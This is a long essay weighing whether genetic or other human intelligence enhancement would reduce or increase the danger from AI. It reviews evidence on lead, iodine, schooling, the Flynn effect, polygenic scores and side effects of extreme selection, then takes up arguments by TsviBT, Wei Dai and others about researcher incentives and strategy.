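The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that enhancing people's intelligence without also improving their morals is dangerous. They start from the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. Scientific progress puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of smaller groups, and eventually perhaps of single individuals. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress, and even if almost everyone is decent, one person who isn't could use such a weapon.

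Suppose that only people with an IQ of 175 or more could design a weapon capable of ending civilization, and that one in 100,000 of them would want to use it. About 2,300 people alive today have the ability, so the chance that at least one of them would want to use the weapon is about 2%. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, about 250,000 people would have the ability, and the chance would rise to 92%. If intelligence makes people kinder, the one-in-100,000 rate already includes that effect, so the risk would be lower only if the effect became stronger among people at that level. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a small rise in average intelligence could greatly increase a danger that comes from rare individuals.

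Persson and Savulescu conclude that people should urgently look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness, using drugs or genetic methods if necessary. They argue that if these methods proved safe and effective, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water. They think that until then, faster cognitive progress may do more harm than good.

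John Harris, another philosopher, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better thinking is itself the most promising kind of moral enhancement. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which education and reasoning can correct. Stronger feelings are a poor substitute, because a person still has to work out which action is right. Someone who feels intense sympathy for one victim may harm many others by trying to help. Harris also objected that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom, and that there is no virtue in doing what one can't help doing.

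Some evidence supports Harris. Thomas Frisell and colleagues studied about 700,000 Swedish men who took an intelligence test at around 18. Those with higher scores were less often convicted of violent crimes, and about half of the link remained when the researchers compared full brothers who had grown up together. Some clever offenders may avoid being caught, but for violent crime this probably explains only part of the difference.

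Persson and Savulescu answered that a person who is too kind to commit murder is no less free than a murderer. They also deny that knowing what is right is enough to make people do it, and Schwitzgebel and Rust's findings about ethicists support this. Harris's argument works best for people who do harm because they are mistaken, while Persson and Savulescu's works best for people who do harm knowingly. Since Persson and Savulescu's argument is about rare individuals, a modest improvement in the average person's behaviour doesn't answer it. But the same rise in intelligence would also produce many more people able to invent vaccines, detectors and other defences, which the calculation above leaves out.

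Nobody has a reliable method of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu discuss the hormone oxytocin, which early experiments linked to trust. Later experiments suggested that it may mainly increase generosity towards one's own group, and researchers have struggled to repeat many of the original results. Finding a better method and deciding which feelings to strengthen would be hard scientific and philosophical problems. A government that waited for solutions to both before enhancing anyone's intelligence might wait a very long time, and it would have to rely on people as they are now to find them.

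## Would raising intelligence have the effects that natural differences suggest?

Most of the evidence about how intelligence affects science, wisdom and values comes from comparing people who already differ in it. Enhancement would change a person's intelligence, and that could have very different results. Clever children tend to have educated parents, good schools and a lot of curiosity. If these advantages also make people wiser, clever people will be wiser on average even if their intelligence contributes nothing.

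After allowing for errors in the tests, the correlation between intelligence and wisdom is very roughly 0.2. Suppose a treatment raises people's IQs by three standard deviations, from 100 to 145. How much wiser they become depends entirely on where the correlation comes from:

| Source of the correlation | Gain in wisdom from +3 SD of IQ |
|---|---|
| Intelligence makes people wiser | +0.6 SD |
| Half comes from intelligence, half from shared causes | +0.3 SD |
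| Family, schooling or personality produces both | none |
| Wise habits of thought help people score well on IQ tests | none |

A gain of 0.6 SD would make the average treated person wiser than about 73% of people today. In the bottom two rows, the treatment would produce someone with an IQ of 145 and the judgment of an average person. A study that measures IQ and wisdom once, in untreated people, would find the same 0.2 in all four cases. The true effect could also be larger than 0.2, if something that raises intelligence also tends to reduce wisdom.

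The personality trait of openness is a plausible shared cause of intelligence and wisdom. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop et al., 2022) combined studies of 162,636 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between openness and intelligence. Openness has a correlation of 0.18 with wisdom on tests scored by raters. If openness causes both, it creates a correlation of about 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036 between them, roughly a quarter of the 0.15 that psychologists find on those tests. But Anglim and colleagues also note that people tend to enjoy what they are good at, so intelligence may make people more open. In that case, raising intelligence would also bring the part of the benefit that comes through openness.

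To separate these possibilities, researchers need cases where something raised intelligence, or at least test scores, among people who weren't selected for already being clever. Governments and salt companies have unintentionally created several such cases.

### Lead

Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or about 2.6 points each, according to an estimate cited in Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024). The same researchers later estimated the damage to mental health and personality. If lead harms intelligence, mental health and personality, a population with uneven exposure will show a link between low intelligence and poor self-control even if neither causes the other.

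Sweden provides an unusually good test. Between 1973 and 1981 the government cut the maximum amount of lead in petrol by 80%. Children in neighbourhoods with a lot of lead in the air benefited most, while those in cleaner places saw little change. *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2017) followed 800,000 children and compared those born in the same neighbourhood in different years. It estimated exposure from samples of moss, which has no roots and so takes up lead only from the air.

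Children with less exposure to lead got better grades, finished school more often and committed fewer crimes. Cutting blood lead from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre made high-school completion 10% more likely and lowered convictions for property crime by 3 percentage points. Grönqvist and colleagues found that the children had become less impulsive, more emotionally stable and more conscientious, with no consistent change in cognitive skills. Without these measurements, the better outcomes might have been mistaken for signs of higher intelligence.

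The studies of intelligence don't all agree. *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson 2009), an earlier draft from the same project, reported better cognitive ability in children exposed to less lead. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005) pooled studies from several countries and found that lead was linked to lower intelligence even below 7.5 micrograms per decilitre of blood, with no sign of a safe threshold. But those studies compared children with different exposures, and poorer children often live where there is more lead, so poverty may explain part of the link. The Swedish method handles this problem much better. Its results suggest that at fairly low levels, removing lead improved behaviour mainly through something IQ tests don't measure.

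### Iodine

Adding iodine to salt comes closer to a real enhancement programme. A fetus needs iodine for its brain to develop, and people far from the sea often got too little. The Morton Salt Company began selling iodized salt across the United States in 1924, and it was available almost everywhere within a few years. James Feyrer and colleagues estimated that iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points among the people most deficient in iodine. They had no IQ scores, so they inferred the effect from how often the army assigned recruits to the Air Force, which took men with higher test scores.

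In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) studied what happened to these people later by comparing those born just before and just after 1924, in states with more and less iodine deficiency. Income rose by 11%, mostly because more young women took jobs. Men who worked earned only about 1% more. Time in school rose by about two weeks. Adhvaryu and colleagues suggest that better job prospects may have drawn some able teenagers out of school, cancelling part of the effect on education.

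These gains are worthwhile, but they may not all come from intelligence. Iodine deficiency also causes tiredness and slow speech, so some people may have earned more because they had more energy. The experimental evidence for the 15-point figure is also weak. *The effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on early childhood neurodevelopment* (2015) mentions two trials, both more than thirty years old, in severely deficient regions. Apart from cretinism, a severe disability caused by lack of iodine in the womb, the trials found no difference in IQ between children whose mothers received iodine and those whose mothers did not.

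*Iodine Supplementation in Mildly Iodine-Deficient Pregnant Women* (Verhagen, Gowachirapant and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit to the children of Thai women with milder deficiency who took supplements while pregnant. According to a 2025 review, *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes*, the question is still open. Older children may respond better. *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* (2013) describes trials in Albania and New Zealand in which mildly deficient 10- to 13-year-olds did better on reasoning puzzles after taking iodine.

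Supplying iodine and removing lead both repair damage, which is easier than improving a healthy brain. They give a child the brain that children with enough iodine and no lead exposure already had. TsviBT wants governments to eliminate lead poisoning but expects this to do little to raise the maximum intelligence people reach.

### An extra year of school

School is the best-tested way of raising the scores of healthy people. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Clever children stay in school longer, so the studies had to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ability, which they did in three ways:

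| Method | Gain from one extra year | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same score before their schooling diverged | 1.2 points | 63 |
| Use laws that forced some children to stay longer | 2.1 points | 48 |
| Compare children just old enough to start school with those just too young | 5.2 points | 10 |

The largest estimate is the least useful for predicting adult intelligence. It comes from children still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that tested whether the gain lasted. Many of the tests also covered reading, arithmetic or science, which the children had just been studying. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 points on the others.

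The studies of new laws give better evidence. When Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, towns made the change at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway used the differences in timing to estimate that each extra year raised young men's IQ scores by 3.7 points. Across all the studies of new laws, the effect was about as large in people in their seventies as in 18-year-olds. The first method's estimate, however, fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83.

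Whether school raises general intelligence is less clear. An IQ score averages several tests, so it rises even if someone improves at only a few of them. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took a set of tests around age 70. The scores best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising the general ability that all the tests draw on.

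School may also change people's values. Charlotte Cavaille and John Marshall studied laws that raised the school leaving age in several Western European countries and found that the extra schooling made people less hostile to immigrants. This supports the idea that some of clever people's tolerance comes from their education. But schooling also brings pupils knowledge, better jobs and different friends, and the study can't show which of these changed their minds.

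Nobody knows how much the gains from extra years of education add up. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expect each further year to help less, and the laws affected only people who would otherwise have left school early. A mathematician with a doctorate has already had over twenty years of education, so another year would probably add very little.

### The Flynn effect

The largest rise in test scores was unplanned. During the twentieth century, average scores rose in most of the countries that kept records, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found that scores rose by 2.8 IQ points per decade overall, by 4.1 points on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, and by 2.1 points on acquired knowledge. The average IQ still appears as 100 because test makers reset it each time they revise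 a test.

Dutch conscripts gained about 20 IQ points on a reasoning test between 1952 and 1982. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size multiplies the number of people above 150 by about fifty, which would have given the Netherlands more than 300,000 of them. If those points meant what they mean in comparisons between people, the country should have had many more geniuses. Flynn looked for signs of this in newspapers and patent records in the 1980s. He found no report of a Dutch renaissance, and argued that the tests could not be measuring intelligence itself.

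The gains were also very uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions such as "How are dogs and rabbits alike?" but only 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Vocabulary is usually one of the best single measures of general intelligence, so a rise in general intelligence should have raised vocabulary scores a lot. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested this formally on five data sets and found that a rise in the ability common to all the tests could not explain the pattern of gains in any of them.

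Flynn's explanation was that people had learned to think in categories. In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Soviet Central Asia that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had camels. Some answered that a big city probably would. They answered this way because they saw no reason to draw conclusions about places they hadn't seen, not because they lacked intelligence. School and office work train people to treat such questions as puzzles, and that habit raises their IQ scores.

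Flynn thought the same habit improved moral reasoning. He recalled asking his father, born in 1885 and mildly prejudiced about race, how he would feel if his skin turned black. His father replied that it was the dumbest thing Flynn had ever said, because nobody's skin does that. A person who won't consider an imaginary case can't use it to test a principle. In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that a "moral Flynn effect" had helped reduce violence and extend rights to more groups.

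The idea is plausible, but the timing fits only loosely. Scores were already rising in several countries before the Second World War. In the United States, violent crime rose steeply from the 1960s to the early 1990s while scores kept climbing. Many other things changed too, including incomes, television and the right of women and minorities to vote, so nobody can isolate how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. If Flynn is right, the improvement came from a way of thinking that people can teach, so it would be weak evidence of what a larger innate capacity would do.

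The lack of additional geniuses is therefore weak evidence against enhancement, since general intelligence probably rose much less than test scores did. It is a strong reason not to judge an enhancement programme by scores alone, because a treatment could add 20 points to people's scores without making them better at research.

### Siblings and polygenic scores

A genetic method might avoid that problem. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) found that a single factor accounted for about 58% of the genetic variation in seven mental tests. Selecting for variants linked to one ability should therefore raise the others too, as an improvement in general intelligence would.

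Polygenic scores have become more accurate, but their accuracy is still modest. In 2024 TsviBT relied on a score that explained more than 12% of the variation in IQ. In 2025 the embryo-screening company Herasight reported one that explained about 16%, or about a fifth after allowing for errors in the IQ tests. Such scores don't help much in predicting an individual's IQ. Without any information, a prediction has a typical error of 15 points, and a score that explains 16% of the variation reduces it to 13.7. The scores predict the average of a large group much better, because the errors mostly cancel.

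Part of that accuracy comes from the home and school that parents choose. Parents' genes influence those choices and are also passed on to the child. A child's score therefore carries information about the home as well as the child's own brain, but embryo selection changes only the child's genes.

Comparing siblings largely removes this problem. Each child gets a random half of each parent's variants, so differences between full siblings' scores are essentially random. Saskia Selzam and colleagues compared British twins and found that predictions from polygenic scores for intelligence and school achievement were about 60% stronger between families than within them. Almost all of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the families' socioeconomic status.

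This affects how much selection would achieve. If a score explains 12% of the variation in IQ, an increase of one standard deviation (SD) in the score goes with an increase of √0.12 ≈ 0.35 SD in IQ, or about 5 points. If the effect within families is smaller by the ratio Selzam and colleagues found, the increase is only about 3 points. This correction may be too large for newer scores, since much of the older work relied on genetic studies of how long people stayed in school, which depends heavily on family background.

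Sibling comparisons can also test effects beyond IQ. For example, the sibling with the higher score tends to be more liberal, and the random inheritance of genes between siblings makes it more likely that genes contribute to this difference. But a variant linked to IQ may also affect patience or curiosity independently of IQ. This doesn't matter to parents choosing between embryos, because they get all the effects of the variants together. But someone who planned to raise adult intelligence with electrodes could not assume that the same benefits would follow.

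Nobody appears to have compared siblings' polygenic scores with how wise they are, so researchers still can't rule out any row in the table of possible gains in wisdom.

### What else would change?

If genes that raise IQ also affect personality or mental illness, then selecting for IQ would change those as well. Among ordinary people, most of the links are small:

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Source |
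|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotion) | −0.09 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | about 0 | Anglim and colleagues |

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports almost the same correlation with neuroticism, −0.08, from about 403,000 people. Within neuroticism, the correlation is −0.18 for proneness to depression and −0.07 for anxiety. The figures are part of a larger project, *Of Anchors & Sails*, which drew on data from about 2 million people. The researchers corrected the correlations for errors in the tests, so poor questionnaires don't explain why most of them are small.

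If intelligence caused all of these links, raising it by 3 SD would make people 0.6 SD more open and about 0.5 SD less prone to depression. It would not make them more hard-working. This is a drawback for a plan that needs great scientists, because working hours were among the clearest differences between the leaders and their classmates in the study of elite graduate students. Anglim and colleagues also found that more intelligent people are slightly less sociable and less orderly. They discuss a theory that some less able people compensate by being organised.

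Genetic variants linked to higher intelligence tend to be linked to a lower risk of some psychiatric conditions but a higher risk of autism. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed the DNA of about 270,000 people and estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the variants that raise one trait also raise another. Intelligence had a genetic correlation of −0.36 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), −0.27 with depressive symptoms, −0.21 with schizophrenia and 0.25 with autism.

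Even a modest genetic correlation would matter if selection were strong. TsviBT thinks selection on current scores could add 50 IQ points. If genes account for 70% of the variation in IQ, that is about four standard deviations of genetic change. With a genetic correlation of 0.25, genetic liability to autism would rise by about one standard deviation. If 2% of people are autistic and genes account for 80% of the variation in liability, the rate would rise to about 12%. By the same reasoning, schizophrenia would fall from 1% of people to about 0.1%.

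The calculation assumes that the correlations hold far outside the range in which researchers measured them. Clinics selecting for IQ could also select against a rise in autism, though IQ would then rise somewhat less. Not everyone would want them to, since many autistic people are excellent researchers. More generally, geneticists can monitor only the traits they have studied, and no comparable genetic study exists for wisdom, intellectual honesty or the willingness to abandon a favourite idea.

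The choice of genetic score matters too. Perline Demange and colleagues separated the genetics of educational success into a part linked to cognitive ability and a remainder that includes motivation and self-control. Variants in the remainder were associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A clinic that used years of schooling as a substitute for intelligence could therefore raise risks that selecting on a genetic score for IQ alone would lower.

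### Seven standard deviations

These numbers all come from people within about four standard deviations (SD) of the average, and most come from people within two. The gap between TsviBT's target of +7 SD and the smartest people in any large study is larger than the gap between those people and someone with an IQ of 120.

A polygenic score would have to be more extreme than the intelligence it is meant to produce. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation with it of about 0.35, so an IQ of +7 SD would require a score of about +20 SD (7 ÷ 0.35). The highest score among the 8 billion people alive is probably about +6.4 SD. Geneticists estimated the effect of each variant in people who carry an ordinary mixture of them, and have never seen what happens when someone carries nearly all the favourable ones. One advocate has calculated that the human gene pool contains enough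 variants for a predicted IQ of around 1,700, but doubts the number means much, because a baby with all of them might not fit through the birth canal.

Height illustrates what can happen far outside the ordinary range. For an American man, +7 SD is about 2.28 metres, almost exactly the height of the basketball player Yao Ming. Yao was a superb athlete, so a body that far from the average can work very well, but he retired at 30 after repeated foot and ankle injuries. Within the ordinary range, taller men are no more likely than shorter ones to have such injuries, so a study of men between 1.65 and 1.90 metres would not have predicted them.

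The same could happen with any benefit of intelligence. If the link with wisdom is wholly causal and linear, raising IQ by 7 SD would raise wisdom by 1.4 SD. If the link is causal but flattens out at an IQ of 145, the same increase would raise wisdom by only 0.6 SD, and the data up to that point would look almost the same. The link could also steepen, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope.

### Why evolution hasn't already done it

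Evolution gives a general reason to expect that raising intelligence has hidden drawbacks. If a simple change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, and cleverness helped people survive and have children, the change should have evolved long ago. Yudkowsky called this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence doesn't last. TsviBT accepts the law as a constraint on any method of enhancement and lists ways around it.

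Animal breeding shows that such costs can occur. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger brains. Within a few generations, the large-brained females did better on a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. Breeders have also made meat chickens more than four times as heavy at eight weeks as those of the 1950s, which some enthusiasts cite as proof of how far selection can push a trait. But these chickens suffer from lameness and heart failure, although breeders might have avoided some of this if they had cared more about the birds' health.

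TsviBT's most persuasive reply is that every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and natural selection needs many generations to remove the slightly harmful ones. If people differ in intelligence partly because they carry different numbers of these harmful mutations, removing them would help the brain without hurting anything else. The genetic correlations are consistent with this. Savage and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and longer life. If the variants linked to intelligence mostly improved the brain at the body's expense, we would expect a negative correlation.

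Some of the old disadvantages of higher intelligence also matter less now. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden in a famine but is trivial where food is plentiful. Caesarean sections make a large head less dangerous at birth. And natural selection favors only traits that lead to more surviving descendants, while people have other goals. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that people with more of the genetic variants linked to long schooling had slightly fewer children. A government trying to solve alignment probably wouldn't consider that a disadvantage.

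Genetic variants that raise intelligence with little downside may still have been spreading when modern life changed which traits natural selection favored. In a study of ancient DNA from western Eurasia, Ali Akbari and colleagues (2024) reported that variants now linked to higher test scores had become more common over the past 10,000 years. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers identified the variants in people who go to school and take tests, and the same variants may have spread for some other reason.

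These replies make gains of two or three standard deviations look feasible without terrible side effects, since many people already live at those levels and are mostly healthy. They are much less reassuring about +7 SD. There are only so many harmful mutations to remove, and no human body has ever had to support a brain with almost none of them. Side effects too small to notice at +3 SD could be severe at +7 SD, as they were for the chickens.

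An enhancement programme could look for such drawbacks by raising intelligence about two standard deviations at a time and studying each group as adults before going further. It could also use each group's results to correct the polygenic scores. Each group would need about 25 years to grow up and start work, so the fourth group, the first to reach +7 SD, would be ready after about a century. A programme that skipped the intermediate steps would get there 75 years sooner, but any serious problem would first appear in the people it was relying on to solve alignment.

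## Would smarter people reduce the danger from AI or add to it?

Even if an enhancement programme produced excellent researchers with no serious side effects, they could still make AI more dangerous, because nobody can order them all to work on safety. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since reserving it for people of good character would be ethically fraught and probably impossible. Some of the enhanced researchers would therefore build AI.

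The effect depends on how they divide between the two fields. Suppose that 1,000 people now work on alignment and 20,000 on capabilities. At this rate alignment will take 40 years, and capabilities researchers will build a dangerous AI in ten. Then 1,000 enhanced researchers join, each as productive as ten of the others. If progress is proportional to the amount of work, the times become:

| Share of enhanced researchers who choose alignment | Years to solve alignment | Years to a dangerous AI |
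|---|---|---|
| No enhanced researchers | 40 | 10 |
| 5%, about the same as today's researchers | 27 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 8 |

These inputs are guesses, so only the pattern matters. If enhanced people split between the two fields in the same proportions as today's researchers, both fields speed up equally, and dangerous AI still comes first, about three years sooner than it otherwise would. But the alignment field is so small that it gains a lot if the newcomers favour it. With these numbers, alignment is solved first if at least about 42% of them choose it. The real share would have to be higher if alignment work is harder to divide among many people, as TsviBT thinks.

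One reader, commenting on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025), assumed by default that smarter people would speed up safe and dangerous AI equally. The reader argued that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them would probably end up in the same place, "just sooner". Advocates of raising human intelligence need a reason to expect a better outcome.

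### Why TsviBT expects a net benefit

TsviBT's main reason is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is also much easier than getting usable energy from it. If safe AI needs more ideas than dangerous AI, the shortage of ideas holds safety back more, so extra brainpower should help safety more.

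Smarter people wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger just because a safe AI is harder to build than a dangerous one. If a dangerous AI needs ten more ideas and a safe one needs a hundred, having ideas twice as fast halves both waits, and the dangerous AI still comes first. The argument for enhancement is much stronger if today's researchers would never find some of the hundred ideas, because then enhancement makes an impossible task possible. It is also stronger if something stops people from building a dangerous AI as soon as they know how.

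TsviBT also expects more capable AI researchers to recognise the danger sooner. Someone who has played with exponential growth since age eight will be frightened by the first thousand cases of a new disease, while other people wait to see what happens. Even researchers who missed the danger might lose heart if many people who were clearly smarter and better informed told them to stop. At present they can tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology.

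So far, seeing the danger has often not been enough to stop people from building AI. Shane Legg, who first heard about AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. The next year he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they continued to build AI afterward. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google that year to speak freely about the danger. TsviBT could answer that the company heads think disaster is possible rather than nearly certain, and that a smarter person would see how likely it is. The reader who commented on Dai's post considered this idea but rejected it because, among the people the reader knew of, awareness of AI risk seemed to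 have little to do with raw intelligence.

Enhancement might also weaken the case for building AGI at all. Supporters of AGI say it would cure diseases and produce great wealth, and TsviBT thinks millions of human geniuses could do the same without the risk. In the discussion of TsviBT's *New cause area* (2026), a post on a forum for people who try to do the most good they can, a commenter called David T objected that companies are building AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper than people and to arrive much sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. TsviBT replied that the promise of cures would matter most if governments were considering a worldwide ban, since people would then ask what they were giving up. But these geniuses have not been born yet, so a patient with cancer today would be unlikely to accept their future cures as a fair substitute for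 AGI's.

### The reversal test

TsviBT's shortest argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. TsviBT concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised this form of argument in *The Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one study they cite, researchers offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

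The test works for anything that can go up or down by degrees. It involves asking people who think raising it would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they are claiming the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels have this property, so they need to explain why this one does.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four reasons someone might oppose both raising and lowering intelligence. Evolution may already have found the best level, the burdens of changing may outweigh the benefits, the change may be too risky, or we may have no duty to create people whose lives would go better. They find none of these convincing. In their second test, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear,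 which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before it came. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that people would welcome the same gain if there had never been a poison.

Both tests strongly support the view that somewhat higher intelligence would be good overall. They are less convincing about AI, because a person could reasonably reject TsviBT's first step. Designing advanced chips and training methods takes rare ability, so a slightly less able humanity would probably build AGI later. Such a world would be worse in most other ways, but TsviBT's version of the test concerns only the danger from AI. Bostrom and Ord accept that someone who would welcome the opposite change may pass the test. Their example is the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children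 are like.

Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore suits an increase of 5 IQ points much better than TsviBT's target of +7 SD. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought and that its opponents have another way to answer it.

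TsviBT also responds that governments and professions have adapted to people as they are now, and that a rapid change could damage their ability to control dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord would call this a transition cost, a one-time harm accepted in return for a permanent benefit. That is normally a good reply, but a temporary loss of control could be fatal if it came just as AI was becoming dangerous.

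### Money, regulation and conflict

*HIA and X-risk part 2* begins its case against enhancement with the incentives enhanced people would face. AI companies offer high salaries and status, while the benefits of preventing a disaster go to everyone and may take decades to appear. The companies could also try to recruit enhanced people. Young researchers already join them despite years of public warnings, so it would be optimistic to expect enhanced children to behave very differently.

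TsviBT distinguishes two kinds of capabilities research. One applies methods that already work on a huge scale, which requires money, chips and electricity. The other looks for new ideas about how minds work. Enhancement would directly speed up the search for ideas more, because that search is limited by a shortage of difficult ideas. Unfortunately, the search is also harder to regulate, because a few people with ordinary computers are harder for inspectors to find than a giant data centre.

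The people trying to restrain AI would gain less from enhancement than researchers would. They already know how to explain the danger to a politician, but they need time to do it thousands of times, and the politicians need time to take it in, deal with their other problems and negotiate. Almost all of those politicians are already alive today and will get little or no enhancement. What people care about also changes slowly, for similar reasons. If researchers speed up and regulators don't, control could fail quite suddenly, as control of tax evasion and film piracy has in some places.

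TsviBT replies that if enhancement is available to everyone, it also helps the majority who don't want anyone to build a dangerous AI, and they can use their extra ability to restrain the few who do. That may be true in the long run, but in the first decades the enhanced people would be young adults, old enough to do brilliant research but mostly too young to lead government ministries.

Conflict could begin before the enhanced children grew up. An AI company might hurry because its leaders feared that enhanced people would later replace them or shut them down. A government that learned of a rival's enhancement programme might spend more on AI to keep up. The danger would then rise within months, decades before any help from the children.

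Within countries, people would argue about enhancement itself. TsviBT puts public support for using genetic methods to raise intelligence at very roughly 30%. One commenter on TsviBT's forum post, who regarded the subject as eugenics, wrote that even discussing it drives people away and damages charitable work in poorer countries. Another, titotal, thought that enhanced people would come to despise everyone else. If Bulgaria adopted the technology and Romania banned it, titotal expected Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferiors, as groups throughout history have done. TsviBT answered that enhanced children would vary a lot and come from many backgrounds, so there would be no clear dividing line, especially if the technology were cheap. This answer is fair for gains of 10 or 15 points, but it doesn't work for people at +7 SD, because nobody else would be nearly as intelligent.

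A bitter argument about enhancement would take political attention away from an AI treaty. But it could make politicians more willing to regulate powerful technologies, including AI, so this part of the case is quite speculative.

### Wei Dai's argument about strategic competence

Wei Dai, who raised the strategic competence objection to TsviBT, has favoured enhancement for more than twenty years. In 2004 Dai urged Yudkowsky's institute to warn people about unsafe AI and study ways to amplify human intelligence instead of trying to build a friendly AI itself.

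In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai argues that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145 (about 11 million by Dai's first count) are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Dai gives Terence Tao as an example. Dai says these people can no longer be excused for never having thought about AI, as they might have been ten years ago. Dai infers that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancing intelligence would not fix humanity's main weakness, and it could make things worse by creating more and harder strategic problems.

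Dai also points to how long it took anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. Dai's 2025 post gives the example of Yudkowsky's institute, which for years planned for a small team to build an AI that would change the world. Dai thinks people could have known this was a bad plan without knowing how hard alignment was, since a small team could easily overlook a fatal mistake. Yet few people argued against it, and Dai asks why nobody whose job was to think about such things tried to talk the institute out of it.

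After TsviBT pointed out that 11 million was too high, Dai had AI models redo the estimate several times:

| Assumption | People above IQ 145 |
|---|---|
| Average of 100 worldwide | 11 million |
| Average of 90 worldwide | 1 million |
| Separate averages by region | 7.5 million |
| The same, with a lower average for China | about 6 to 7 million |

None of these figures is reliable. Changing China's assumed average by one point changed the total by a million, and some of the data may come mainly from Shanghai and Beijing, where scores are likely to be higher. The argument still holds after the correction, because almost none of one million people is as striking as almost none of 11 million. But Dai noticed that, on the regional estimates, more than half of these people live in China. Many of them may have seen little of a debate held largely in English.

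TsviBT's main answer was that strategic competence, like wisdom, deep empathy or the ability to organise large groups, needs high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has yet identified. People with those traits can achieve much more if they are more intelligent, while people without them can partly compensate with intelligence and good ideas, but only with a lot of effort. So TsviBT still thinks enhancement is valuable, along with better parenting and a healthier intellectual culture for the children to grow up in.

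On this view, raising intelligence would produce more good strategists but not a larger proportion of them. If one very intelligent person in 10,000 has the other traits, a million more very intelligent people would include about 100 good strategists and 999,900 others. The benefit depends on whether the 100 can influence the rest. The reader who commented on Dai's 2025 post doubted that they could, arguing that millions of people are already cleverer than the leaders of governments and AI companies but are not in charge.

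Another explanation is that many intelligent people have thought about the risk and disagree with Dai. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. Others may take the danger seriously but see nothing useful they could do. TsviBT, who spent about a decade on alignment, thinks that adding resources to that research now "basically doesn't help". If so, a mathematician who stays in mathematics may not be making a mistake.

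This explanation is a better defense of intelligent people's judgment than of the enhancement plan. If people as able as Hinton and LeCun can disagree about the danger, enhanced people might too, and many of them would then build AI without thinking they were doing wrong.

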